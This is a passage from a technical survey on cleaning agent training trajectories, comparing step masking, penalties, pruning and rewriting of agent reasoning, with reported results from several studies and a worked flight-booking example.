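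Yang and colleagues got the opposite result when they masked inspections. Their agents work in a terminal, where commands such as listing a folder or printing a file reveal something without changing it. They trained students on 8,100 successful runs and masked every step that contained only such commands, but left the results in the context. With masking, a 32B student's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 fell from 20.6% to 13.8%, and an 8B student's fell from 10.5% to 3.8%. Evidently, the students needed to learn to make the inspections, not just see the results.

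This also removed about 40% of the steps from the loss, so part of the drop could come from having less to train on. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues masked the same number of steps in three different ways, about 0.8 per run. They call an inspection "targeted" if the agent later acts on the same file or folder, or a closely related one:

| Inspections masked | Score of the 32B student |
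|---|---|
| None | 20.6% |
| Untargeted | 19.7% |
| Random | 19.1% |
| Targeted | 17.2% |

(The paper's text gives 17.6% for targeted inspections.)

An annotator judging by hindsight would often call untargeted inspections redundant, because the agent took no later action on the same files. These inspections include looks at irrelevant files, but also final checks of finished work. If they were useless as training examples, masking them should have left the score unchanged or raised it. The score fell by 0.9 points, which is small enough to be chance. This result is no reason to mask such steps, and masking targeted inspections lowered the score much more, so a developer who masks useful steps by mistake risks a larger loss.

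The two studies are compatible if the choice of steps matters more than their number. Chen and colleagues explicitly kept important observations, while Yang and colleagues removed all inspections.

### Redundant searches in reinforcement learning

In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the agent tries the same task several times. Each run's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes all the steps of a run more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

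Suppose an agent answers a question four times and gets it right twice, once after two searches and once after four. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both correct runs have an advantage of +1. Training therefore reinforces the two extra searches as strongly as the useful ones.

*BranPO* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) masks redundant steps during training. When a correct run is longer than the average correct run on the same question, it goes back to the agent's second-to-last response and tries up to five new continuations from there. If one of them reaches a correct answer in fewer steps, the original extra step counts as redundant. *BranPO* then sets that step's advantage to 0, so training no longer reinforces it, and adds the shorter continuation to the training data.

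This tests redundancy directly, but allowing five attempts makes the test lenient. If skipping a search led to the right answer only 30% of the time, at least one of five attempts would succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). The method would then mask a search that the agent usually needs and reinforce what may be a lucky guess. It also examines only the end of a run, so it misses redundant searches near the beginning.

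Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with and without this masking. The scores are F1, which here measures how closely the agent's answer matches the correct one:

| Question set | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 68.2 | 69.4 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 59.8 |
| MuSiQue | 33.0 | 34.5 |
| Average | 53.7 | 54.6 |

The average gain from masking is under one point, and on HotpotQA masking made no real difference. Its effect on the length of the runs is clearer. When Zhao and colleagues extended training to eight interactions per question, the number of searches grew rapidly without masking and much less with it. Masking redundant searches therefore made the agent search less without making its answers worse, but it is uncertain whether the answers improved.

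Ouyang and colleagues penalise redundant steps instead of masking them. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows their fine-tuning, a successful run earns 10 points, minus 0.1 for every step and another 0.25 for every error. An unneeded step therefore loses 0.1 points and an erroneous one 0.35, although an exact repeat counts as an error. These deductions can push a slow but successful run below its group's average, and training would then discourage its recovery steps. To prevent this, the method sets the advantage of those steps to 0. It does the same for errors in successful runs with above-average rewards, because training would otherwise reinforce those errors. With these advantages set to 0, the agent solved 65.9% of tasks, against 63.1% without the change, and its error rate was 6.1% instead of 7.7%.

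### What each kind of mislabel costs

Annotators and critics will sometimes call a redundant step wrong or a wrong step redundant. The cost depends on how the developer uses the labels. Suppose an annotator calls the repeated query in step 4 of the flight run wrong, or the policy misreading in step 6 redundant:

| Treatment | Step 4 called wrong | Step 6 called redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Mask wrong steps, keep redundant ones | The agent doesn't learn the repeat, so little is lost | The agent learns to misread the policy |
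| Mask both | No effect | No effect |
| Mask wrong steps, delete redundant ones | The repeat stays in the context | The fare record disappears, and step 7 corrects a mistake that isn't there |
| Discard any run with a wrong step | The whole run may be lost | The agent may learn the misreading |

Slinko and colleagues mask wrong steps and keep redundant ones, so labelling a wrong step redundant is worse than the reverse, because the agent learns to reproduce the error. Their critic missed 72% of harmful steps, labelling them good or unnecessary, and all of these kept their full weight in training. OpenCUA, a project on computer-using agents, skips both incorrect and redundant steps in training, so confusing the two makes no difference there.

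The critic can also flag a useful step as harmful. Let q be the share of flagged steps that are really wrong, h the harm of imitating a wrong step and b the benefit of imitating a sound one. Masking the flagged steps pays if

q × h > (1 − q) × b.

At the critic's precision of 0.604, masking helps only if h is more than about 0.66 times b. If half of the false alarms are redundant steps, which can be masked without losing any benefit, the threshold falls to about 0.33 times b. Real errors are probably rarer in successful runs, so a larger share of the flagged steps there should be false alarms. If precision in those runs were only 0.4, h would have to exceed 1.5 times b. Masking could then help in failed runs and hurt in successful ones, which is the pattern Slinko and colleagues found.

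Ouyang and colleagues' student models scored 1.7 to 4.0 points lower when training included about 2.4 erroneous steps per run that could have been masked. Yang and colleagues' student scored 3.4 points lower when training left out about 0.8 targeted inspections per run. The tasks and students differ too much for an exact comparison, but wrongly masking a useful check may lower a student's score as much as imitating an error.

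Masking a step is safer when annotators can't decide whether it is wrong or merely redundant, and keeping it is safer when they can't decide whether it is redundant or useful exploration. Li and colleagues' rule of marking ambiguous steps as incorrect suits only the first case, so annotators should record which labels they hesitated between. Developers could also give doubtful steps a weight between 0 and 1, which the weighted loss allows but Slinko and colleagues leave to future work.

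## Rewriting the reasoning in labelled trajectories

Masking a step leaves its text unchanged. Many developers go further and rewrite the agent's reasoning, because a thought may be wrong even though its action is sound, or may refer to a step they have deleted. The student agent then learns from reasoning written after the run.

### Four kinds of change

| Change | What goes in | What stays fixed | What comes out | What can break |
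|---|---|---|---|---|
| New label | A step and its old label | All the text | The same run with a different label | Scores and agreement figures based on the old label |
| Edit by hand | A step that a person finds faulty | The observations and any text the person leaves alone | An original and a corrected version | The observation may no longer follow from the action |
| Deletion and repair | A run and a list of redundant steps | The remaining actions and observations | A shorter run with some new thoughts | Thoughts may refer to deleted steps, or actions may use information that has gone |
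| New thought for a recorded action | The request, the history and the action | The action and its observation | A reason for the action | The reason may have played no part in the agent's choice |

Relabelling a step is the only edit that leaves its text unchanged. If an annotator changes the label on step 2 of the flight run from redundant to exploratory, the developer may decide to keep the step in the training data, but the student model still trains on the same words.

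### Edits by people

Potato's *Trajectory Correction → SFT/DPO Training Data* describes an editor that shows each step's original text beside an editable copy and highlights the changed words. Annotators can edit only the actions unless the project turns on editing for thoughts. The tool saves the original run, the corrected run and a list of the edits.

It also exports two kinds of training data. For supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to reproduce the corrected run. For direct preference optimisation (DPO), the student gets both versions, with the corrected run C marked as preferred and the original O as rejected. The usual loss is

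−log σ(β [log(p(C)/p₀(C)) − log(p(O)/p₀(O))]),

where p₀ is the model before this training, β is a positive constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training raises the probability of the corrected run relative to the original. A preference pair can therefore teach a student to avoid a recorded mistake, which masking can't do.

However, the pair doesn't record why the annotator made each edit. If someone corrects the misreading in step 6 and shortens the redundant thought in step 8, both old thoughts become rejected text. Potato can prompt annotators for a reason for every edit, but this setting is off by default, so projects that need to distinguish wrong thoughts from redundant ones should turn it on.

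The exporter leaves out runs that nobody edited, on the grounds that an unchanged run adds nothing to training. Such runs can't form preference pairs, which need two different versions, but those that an annotator has read and found sound are good examples for supervised fine-tuning. Without them, the training set contains only runs that needed repair. The exporter also produces three records for a run edited by three annotators, so that run counts three times.

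Edited actions cause a more serious problem. Suppose an annotator corrects step 2 of the flight run so that the agent queries FA-1003. Unless someone reruns the step, the recorded observation still describes FA-1002, and the student is trained on a correct query that returns the wrong flight.

Gu, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile-R1*, had people correct an agent's thoughts. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, attempted 1,510 instructions in 28 Chinese phone apps, producing 4,635 runs with 24,521 steps. Annotators checked each thought and rewrote it if it was incorrect or "correct but redundant". They then clarified the description of the action and checked the tool call against the screenshot. The rewritten thoughts follow a fixed pattern of current screen, next action and purpose. In the paper's example, the agent is on the home screen and will tap the Taobao app to enter Taobao.

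Redundant and wrong thoughts therefore end up in the same form, and the paper mentions no label that tells them apart. The pattern also has no obvious place for a thought like the one in step 7 of the flight run, where the agent admits a mistake.

After fine-tuning on 1,000 of these runs, the model chose the right action on 75.7% of test steps, up from 54.5%, and got every step right in 24.4% of test runs, up from 7.2%. On 50 tasks on real phones, however, its success rate fell slightly after the same fine-tuning. We can't tell from these results whether rewriting the thoughts helped, because the training also taught the model corrected actions, an output format and the apps themselves, and Gu and colleagues trained no model on the uncorrected thoughts for comparison.

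The study also gives no agreement figure for the rewritten thoughts. It tests agreement only on GPT-4o's scores for whole runs, which matched the majority of three people on 21 of 30 runs and were one level off on the other nine. It is still unknown whether two annotators would find the same thoughts redundant.

Editing during the run avoids mismatched observations. In the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), on agents that operate computers, the model proposes a thought and an action at each step, and the annotator either accepts them or replaces them with better ones. The environment then carries out the chosen action, so the next observation is real. Models can also avoid the mismatch after a run by solving the task again. In *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (2026), one model turns a successful run into a plan, another removes leaked information from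 the plan, and a third uses the plan to solve the task. This method requires a full new run and new labels for every step.

### Deleting steps and repairing the gap

*WebClipper* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shortens the runs of agents that search the web. It starts with runs by Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open-source research agent, on questions that the agent answered correctly in one or two of four attempts. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, turns each run into a graph made of action nodes, which each represent one step's thought and action, and information nodes, which each represent one fact, starting with the user's question. Arrows lead from each fact to the actions that relied on it, and from each action to the facts it produced.

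A program then looks for a small set of actions that can support the answer:

1. It gives each action a cost of 1 and each fact a cost of 0, and finds the cheapest route from the question to every node.
2. It works backward from the final answer. For each action it reaches, it keeps all the facts the action relied on. For each fact, it keeps only the action on the cheapest route.
3. It deletes every action it hasn't reached.

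In the flight run, steps 3 and 4 both produce the details of FA-1003, so the program would keep at most one of them. The same applies to a second search that only confirms a known fact, because an earlier step already produced that fact. The method therefore penalises checking, much as the shortest-path test does.

The model may draw a graph wrongly, so WebClipper builds three graphs for each run. It accepts a list of necessary actions only if at least two graphs give exactly the same list, and otherwise discards the run. The safeguard is sensible, but it probably removes the longest and most complicated runs most often.

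When steps are deleted, some thoughts end up after steps they didn't originally follow. Wang and colleagues give an example in which an agent searches for the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics, opens a page about the 2019 prize and then writes, "The previous page was about the 2019 prize". If the method deletes that visit, the thought refers to a page the student never sees. Training on it could teach the student to invent failed attempts. In the rewritten thought, the agent notes that it has found relevant results and decides to open the page on the 2020 prize.

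WebClipper leaves a thought alone if the step before it was also its neighbour in the original run. If not, Qwen3-235B rewrites the thought while the action stays the same. It sees the kept history, the deleted steps and the old thought, and produces three candidates. Tongyi-DeepResearch, the agent that will train on the data, then scores each candidate by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | all text before it)),

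where the n tokens are the words or parts of words in the thought. If the agent gives every token a probability of 0.5, perplexity is 2, and at 0.25 it is 4. The candidate with the lowest perplexity is the one most like the agent's own writing. But perplexity doesn't measure truth, so a fluent reference to a deleted page could still win.

The repair can also miss references. If the agent had mentioned the 2019 page again five steps later, between two steps that were always neighbours, that thought would remain. The rewriting prompt adds to the risk by telling the model to incorporate the reasoning from any failed attempts among the deleted steps, but also to add nothing that is absent from the kept history. These instructions seem to conflict, and a model that follows the first may put back the reference that the rewrite should remove.

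Wang and colleagues tested the original agent and three versions with further training on four sets of research questions. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of tool-call rounds:

| Further training | xbench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp | GAIA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3%, 14.3 | 41.0%, 63.7 | 68.2%, 20.6 | 35.8%, 23.9 |
| Unpruned runs | 74.6%, 17.1 | 46.7%, 63.8 | 68.3%, 23.5 | 36.3%, 23.7 |
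| Pruned runs | 71.3%, 10.8 | 42.7%, 56.5 | 68.4%, 14.4 | 35.3%, 18.6 |
| Pruned runs, plus runs with nothing to prune | 73.3%, 12.6 | 46.7%, 60.4 | 69.5%, 19.9 | 36.1%, 21.1 |

Training on pruned runs cut rounds by about 21% and tokens by 19.4% compared with the original agent, with almost the same accuracy. The saving was similar compared with training on unpruned runs, but accuracy averaged over the four sets was lower, at 54.4% rather than 56.5%. Training on unpruned runs made the agent more accurate, and pruning removed most of that gain while making runs shorter.

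Adding runs in which the method had found nothing to delete brought average accuracy back to 56.4%, and the agent took 11% fewer rounds than after training on unpruned runs. This looks like the best compromise in the table. But the differences are small, and GAIA had only 103 questions, so a single question changes its accuracy by about one percentage point.

A simpler method did much worse. When Qwen3-235B read each run and removed the rounds it classified as redundant, the trained agent's accuracy on BrowseComp fell to 22.0%. This is consistent with models' poor scores on RedundancyBench. Repairing the thoughts in these runs didn't raise performance to the level of the graph method, so removing the wrong steps evidently caused much of the drop.

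The evidence for the repair itself is weaker. Performance collapsed when Wang and colleagues rewrote every thought and also withheld the history from the rewriting model, so either or both changes could have done the harm. They didn't test pruned runs with the old thoughts left in place, which would have shown whether the gaps need repair at all. The argument from the Nobel example is still good, but no score supports it yet.

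### Writing a reason for a known action

A model can also write new thoughts for actions that are already fixed. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *SynPlanResearch-R1* to clean up runs they had deliberately steered. To get examples with more searching than models usually do, they used a program to draw a random plan of three to eight tool calls for each run. A cue at the start of each thought nudged Qwen3-32B towards the planned call, for example by suggesting that one of the links might be worth inspecting. The model followed the plan in 28% of runs when given the plan alone, and in 77% when the cues were added.

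The cues made the thoughts long and unnatural. After selecting runs with correct answers, Zeng and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the thoughts one at a time, from the first step to the last:

new thoughtₜ = model(request, rewritten steps before t, actionₜ).

Each new thought is based on the rewritten history, which helps keep the run coherent. The main text describes this as paraphrasing, but the old thought isn't among the listed inputs. The model is given the agent's next action, and the prompt requires the new thought to "logically justify the current Action" without changing that action.

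The real reason for many of these actions was a random plan, which the new thoughts can't mention. This does little harm if the action was sensible anyway, but it can hide a redundant one. For step 4 of the flight run, the model would have to justify querying FA-1003 again, and it might write, "I should confirm that the flight is still active." An annotator who sees only the new version could reasonably call the step a check, which would change its label from redundant to exploratory although the action is the same. A wrong action would likewise seem justified. Developers should therefore label actions and decide which ones to remove before this kind of rewriting.

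The rewriting made little difference to the final agent. Without it, the average score on questions that combine several facts was 64.8% instead of 65.0%, and the three other test scores were 0.3 to 1.3 points lower. The paper's text overstates some of these differences by a factor of ten. All the agents went through reinforcement learning, which may have reduced any difference from the fine-tuning data.

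Other projects use the same approach for actions that have no written thoughts. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a thought for each recorded human action. When Wen and colleagues assemble new training runs from old ones, they preset some actions and have the model write only the reasoning.

 

Some evidence suggests that reasoning added afterwards is a poor substitute for what the person actually thought. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* says that adding reasoning to recordings of people at work "proved ineffective" because it was hardly possible to reconstruct what the person had been thinking. The team instead asked people to think aloud, though a model still polished the transcripts before training.

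*UI-TARS* (2025), which describes an earlier agent in the same series, warns that a model that knows the action may write a thought to match it. The paper instead proposes sampling several pairs of thoughts and actions without showing the model the recorded action, and keeping a thought only if it leads to that action. This would probably keep few thoughts for step 4 of the flight run, since an agent that has just read the details of FA-1003 has little reason to request them again. The method might therefore expose some redundant steps that a written justification would hide.

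Hindsight can also leak into a new thought. The annotation prompt in *Agent-Editing World Model* instructs the model to write a forward-looking paragraph using only information available before the action, and a separate justification that may use later consequences. A developer can then train on the first and use the second for review. But the model writes both in one response, so it has already been given the outcome when it writes the forward-looking paragraph, and only the instruction prevents it from using that information there.

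### Rewriting compared with masking

*AgenticRoboRL* compares rewriting with masking directly, but not for redundant steps. Its teacher, a 27-billion-parameter model, plans robot tasks using a memory of earlier attempts, which the 9-billion-parameter student lacks. Many of the teacher's responses were sound and useful but relied on notes that the student couldn't see, and nobody had marked them as redundant or wrong.

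A program flags a response if it contains a keyword about the memory, repeats eight consecutive words from it, or includes a number found only there. One version of the training data masks the flagged responses. The other rewrites their reasoning, leaves the arguments of tool calls unchanged and keeps only rewrites that a judge accepts. The developers tested the student on 800 attempts at simulated robot tasks:

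| Treatment | Responses trained on | Training updates | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | None | 0 | 18.1% |
| Masking | 27,110 | 424 | 55.2% |
| Rewriting | 40,047 | 438 | 60.2% |
| Rewriting | 40,047 | 626 | 64.6% |

Rewriting led by 9.4 points after one pass through each dataset, but the pass through the rewritten data included more updates. At a similar number of updates, the lead was 5.0 points. That lead is about twice the standard error, assuming the two sets of attempts are independent, and a different random seed could also shift it.

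The rewritten dataset has 48% more responses, so the student trained on a wider range of situations. The paper says the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting. Training on the same 40,047 responses with their original wording would isolate it. Some of the gain may also come from facts about the tasks, because an unchanged tool call can still contain information the teacher read from its memory, even after that information is removed from the thought.

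The result suggests that developers can lose useful examples by masking every response that contains an unsuitable thought. It gives no reason to rewrite redundant steps, because a model would learn little from them.

### Why old labels don't survive a rewrite

A step label is a judgment on a particular text in a particular context. If cₜ is everything before step t, then

labelₜ = judgment(cₜ, thoughtₜ, actionₜ, observationₜ).

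Rewriting a thought changes one of these inputs, and deleting a step changes the context of every later step. The old labels may still be right, but nobody has checked them against the edited trajectory.

Suppose a developer deletes step 4 of the flight run and follows WebClipper's rule. Steps 3 and 5 were not neighbours before, so a model rewrites the thought in step 5, although that thought never mentioned step 4. The model has seen the deleted query and writes, "I have checked the flight twice. The refund depends on dates, so I need the fare record." The shortened run contains only one check of FA-1003, so a sound thought has become a false one. The labels now need the following treatment:

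| Old step | New step | What changed | What to do with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the customer | 1 | Nothing | Keep it |
| 2. Query FA-1002 | 2 | Nothing | Keep it |
| 3. Query FA-1003 | 3 | No later step repeats it | Repeat the deletion test |
| 4. Query FA-1003 again | None | Deleted | Store it with the original run |
| 5. Request the fare record, network fault | 4 | New thought | Relabel the thought and check the action |
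| 6. Misread the policy, get the fare record | 5 | Context | Check that the thought is still wrong and the action still useful |
| 7. Correct the misreading, offer the credit | 6 | Context | Check that the mistake it corrects is still there |
| 8. Cancel for a credit | 7 | Context | Check that the thought still repeats the one before |

Deleting step 4 makes step 3 necessary, even though step 3 comes earlier and its text is unchanged. Under the deletion test, step 3 was redundant only while step 4 was present.

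The new numbering also misplaces labels if they are stored by position. The "wrong" label from old step 6 now applies to new step 6, where the agent corrects its mistake. A developer who masks wrong steps would mask the correction and train the student on the misreading. Every step therefore needs a permanent identifier.

For each rewritten run, a project should record:

- the original run, with each annotator's labels
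- what changed in each step, and which label or reason prompted the change
- who or what made the change, including the model and prompt
- what the writer could see, such as the recorded action, the deleted steps or the outcome
- whether anyone reran the actions.

Annotators then need to judge each new thought afresh, checking that it is true, fits the action and doesn't refer to deleted text. They also need to revisit labels that depended on a changed step, such as a duplicate, a correction or a −1 passed on from an earlier mistake. A program could find some of the broken references with rules like those in *AgenticRoboRL*, by searching the remaining thoughts for numbers or phrases that appear only in deleted text.

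The outcome label is easier to carry over. It stays valid if only the thoughts changed, because the recorded actions still produced the recorded result. It also stays valid after deleting a lookup that left the environment unchanged, but any other change to the actions requires a new run.

Agreement figures don't apply to the rewritten data either, because they measure how consistently people labelled the old text. Suppose two annotators agreed on 90% of 1,000 steps and a model then rewrites 200 of them. If agreement on the other 800 is still 90%, agreement on the new dataset could be anywhere from 72% to 92%. Kappa is just as uncertain. To measure agreement on the new text, two annotators should independently label a mixed sample of rewritten and unchanged steps, without seeing the old labels or knowing which steps are new. The project can then report agreement on the rewritten steps separately.

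## What agents learn from cleaned and reflective reasoning

A developer who rewrites an agent's reasoning can remove the mistakes, so that the student model trains on a single line of thought from the evidence to the answer. The developer can instead keep the mistakes and explicitly correct them in later thoughts.

### Removing the backtracking or keeping it

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) follow the first policy in *MIRAMIND*. They trained Mindora, an 8-billion-parameter model, to answer questions about mental health, such as whether an online claim is misleading. During data collection, a teacher model searched for the right answer and could revise its reasoning along the way. They then rewrote each successful trace as a single linear chain of reasoning, with headings such as "Symptom Analysis" and a conclusion that had to match the answer. They argue that self-corrections and abandoned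 branches can confuse small student models, and that visible hesitation makes a judgment about someone's mental health less clear.

When Xiao and colleagues left out the rewriting, Mindora's average score over 13 datasets fell from 0.693 to 0.647, and its reasoning grew from about 5 steps to 10. Rewriting helped on ten datasets and hurt on three, and about a third of the average difference came from one dataset with 89 test questions. The rewriting also added headings and forced the conclusion to match the answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing backtracking. They also didn't train a larger student for comparison, so the claim about small models is still an assumption.

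*OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) follows the second policy. Its agents learn from recordings of people doing 22,625 tasks on their own computers, and it accepts imperfect demonstrations. Earlier projects asked annotators for flawless ones, which Wang and colleagues believe limits a model's ability to detect errors and recover from them. In OpenCUA, wrong and redundant actions stay in the record, but the model isn't trained to reproduce them, and the thoughts that follow can identify what went wrong.

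In the flight run, the first approach would rewrite the thought in step 6 as a correct reading of the policy, and step 7 would simply offer the credit. The second would mask steps 4 and 6 and keep the correction in step 7.

The first policy is harder to apply to agents than to Mindora's questions. A rewriter can remove a false belief from a text, but if the agent has cancelled the wrong flight, the cancellation is still in the database. The rewriter would have to write a straight-line thought that ignores the cancellation, or the developer would have to remove the action and rerun the task.

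### How OpenCUA writes its thoughts

The recordings contain actions but no reasoning, so OpenCUA uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to add it. The model has three roles:

1. **Reflector.** For each step, it compares the screenshots from before and after the action. It also checks the action's code and the thought written for it. If the step is wrong or redundant, the reflector explains why and training ignores the step. If the step is correct, it describes what the action changed.
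2. **Generator.** It writes a thought for the step, using the goal, the screenshots, the earlier actions and reflections, and the code of the recorded action. For mouse actions, it also sees a red marker where the person clicked and an enlarged view of that area.
3. **Summarizer.** It turns the person's vague description of the task into a precise goal, then scores the run for difficulty, efficiency and how well it matches the goal.

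The generator receives the earlier reflections as input, so it can write that the last click opened the wrong menu and that the agent should go back. Only these reflections preserve the difference between a redundant step and a wrong one. This processing costs about $0.60 per task.

### Whether reflection teaches recovery

To test the reflective thoughts, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on about 17,000 runs, once with these thoughts and once with the shorter reasoning of an earlier project, Aguvis. On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, the model trained on reflective thoughts had a success rate of 15.3%, compared with 11.5% for the model trained on the shorter reasoning.

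They conjecture that the gain comes from better self-correction, but they didn't measure self-correction separately. The reflective thoughts also contain more planning and more memory of earlier steps, either of which could have helped. The gain is only about 14 tasks, and scores vary between tests. Three tests of the finished 7B agent, with a limit of 15 steps, gave 23.1%, 23.9% and 26.2%. The ablation is therefore reasonable evidence that richer thoughts help, but weak evidence that they do so by teaching the agent to correct its mistakes.

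The satellite-data agents trained on visible recoveries had lower error rates, which is more direct evidence. But an error rate depends on both an agent's ability to avoid mistakes and its ability to recover from them.

OpenCUA's error study found that the agent still had trouble recovering from errors. It sometimes repeated an action indefinitely when the action had no visible effect, even though training had skipped the redundant steps that the reflector caught. It could also insert text one character away from the right place and judge the edit correct.

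In one successful run, the agent recovers from a mistake, but only after giving a confident reason for a wrong click. Its task is to install a browser extension from a folder on the desktop. At step 4 it is already on the right settings page, but it leaves for the online store. At step 5 it clicks "Sign In" and describes signing in as "a necessary step" in its thought. At step 6 it realises that it may not need to sign in and goes back. It reaches the settings page again at step 10, switches on developer mode and continues.

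These agents are now outdated. OpenCUA's largest model completed 45.0% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld benchmark. That was the best open-source result when the paper appeared, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4%. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) reports that by April 2026, multi-agent systems were completing more than 70% of tasks on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. The two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, but we can't infer much about the limits of current agents from the failures of a 2025 agent.

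### Self-rewriting and the length of reasoning

A model can also learn from its own tidied reasoning. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement*, add this to GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at one problem:

1. The model makes four attempts.
2. If any attempt is wrong, the model makes four more in the usual way, and correct answers earn the reward.
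3. If all four are right, the model writes four improved versions of its reasoning and answers again from each one.
4. If the new answers are also right, the rewritten versions earn 1 and the originals earn 0.

With ordinary GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem it always solves, because all the rewards are equal and every advantage is 0. Self-rewriting uses these problems to teach presentation, while the model still learns correctness from the harder ones. The model is prompted to make the text better organised, more coherent and more accurate, but isn't told to shorten it.

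Yao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 10,000 mathematics problems and tested them on mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66.9% | 66.2% | −35% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.1% | 76.5% | −45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 78.8% | −46% |

The reasoning became much shorter in all three models, while ordinary GRPO shortened it by only 8% to 11%. The changes in accuracy are too small to mean much. When Yao and colleagues randomly selected half of the samples for rewriting, instead of selecting only those from problems the model had mastered, the 8B model's accuracy was 77.9% and its reasoning shrank by 37%.

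The 1.7B model was the only one to lose accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that straight reasoning helps small models most. The evidence is weak because each model also wrote its own revisions, and a small model may revise poorly.

None of these models was acting as an agent. Rewriting an agent's thought may lead to a different action, so the developer would have to rerun the environment after each rewrite. These reruns would add much more time than the 10% increase in training time that Yao and colleagues report.

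### Training on damaged reasoning

Another way to find out what students learn from reasoning is to damage it before training. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, did this for mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 solutions by a stronger reasoning model and altered the text in different ways. The scores are averages over four sets of mathematics problems:

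| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the untrained student) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions, unchanged | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning keywords removed, such as "wait" | 63.0% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
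| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% |
| Irrelevant steps inserted, at the 67% setting | 52.0% |

Wrong content lowered the student's score by 2 to 4 points unless every digit was random, whereas broken structure lowered it by 9 to 14 points. The larger drop removed nearly all the benefit of training or left the student worse than before training. Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters much more than the content of individual steps.

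Small differences in the table are unreliable. Removing half of the keywords gave 65.9%, but removing only a fifth gave 62.3%, so chance can evidently shift a score by three points or more. The large gap between the scores for wrong content and broken structure is more reliable.

The deletions are the closest thing here to removing checks, because Li and colleagues split the text into steps at points such as backtracking and self-validation. With 67% of the steps deleted, the student used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as the untrained model but solved fewer problems. It had learned the wording of reflection but not how to reflect, so a developer can't judge reflective training data by how often the word "wait" appears in the student's output.

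More recent work supports part of this conclusion. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that factually flawed traces can train a student well if their reasoning behaviour is intact. In its mathematical example, a solution starts a product at the wrong index and reaches a wrong answer, but expands and cancels the terms as a correct solution would. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) finds that a variety of approaches helps the student more than the exact details of single steps.

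*EPiC* (2025) seems to conflict with other findings on deletion. It keeps the beginning and end of a reasoning trace, removes much of the exploration in the middle, and performs about as well as with the full text. This may be because removing only the middle leaves two coherent passages, whereas scattered deletions break the text in many places. In *EPiC*, cutting individual words worked worse than removing whole steps at random.

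For agents, the best evidence comes from Lù and Reddy. They trained a student with 9 billion parameters on 2,322 successful web runs by Gemini 3 Pro and changed only the reasoning:

| Reasoning in the training runs | WebArena tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.5% |
| Removed | 33.6% |
| Cut off after 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Cut off after 250 characters | 26.8% |
| No training | 31.0% |

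The student solved about 30 fewer of the 381 tasks when it was trained without the thoughts, so the thoughts were clearly useful. Cutting them off after 250 characters was even worse and left the student below its starting level. The difference between removing the thoughts and cutting them off after 500 characters was only ten tasks, which could be chance.

Lù and Reddy suggest that the damage comes from thoughts that stop partway through. A thought usually ends by choosing an action, so a cut probably removes the part that connects the reasoning to what the agent does next. The result doesn't count against short thoughts that are complete, and Gemini itself succeeded more often in the same study with a smaller reasoning budget.

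The experiment didn't test wrong content, so the tolerance for errors seen in mathematics may not carry over to agents. The student model in mathematics had already learned arithmetic, so false digits may have had little effect on it. An agent learning an unfamiliar tool has less prior knowledge to counter a false thought about what the tool does.

### Deciding or justifying

When OpenCUA's generator writes a thought, it already knows which action the person took. It samples from

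p(thought | history, action),

but the trained agent has to write its thought from

p(thought | history).

If the thought favours the recorded action from its first sentence, the student learns to pick an action before reasoning about it, and the rest of the thought can only justify that choice. The same concern applies to SynPlanResearch-R1, where a model justified actions that came from a random plan.

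Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured a similar effect in answers to ordinary questions. They had models write reasoning for answers they could already see. At each point in the text, they then compared a model's uncertainty about the next token with and without the answer in view:

anchoring = average of [H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far)]

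H is entropy, which is high when many continuations seem likely. A large difference means that the answer is steering the text.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end slightly reduced the number of words taken from the answer, but anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.5 on the paper's rescaled measure. Anchoring fell to 33.3 when the model first wrote an abstract outline, with steps such as "plan", "infer" and "evaluate", and then expanded it. Prompts that tell a model to write only what the agent knew before acting, like the one in *Agent-Editing World Model*, may therefore make hindsight less visible without removing it.

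The effect on student models is less clear. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 70.0% to 33.3% after the model was trained on reasoning written with the answer in view. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the training questions, which contained little comparable mathematics. With the outline method and a specially trained teacher, the score was 44.2%, so the way the reasoning was written probably accounts for some of the loss.

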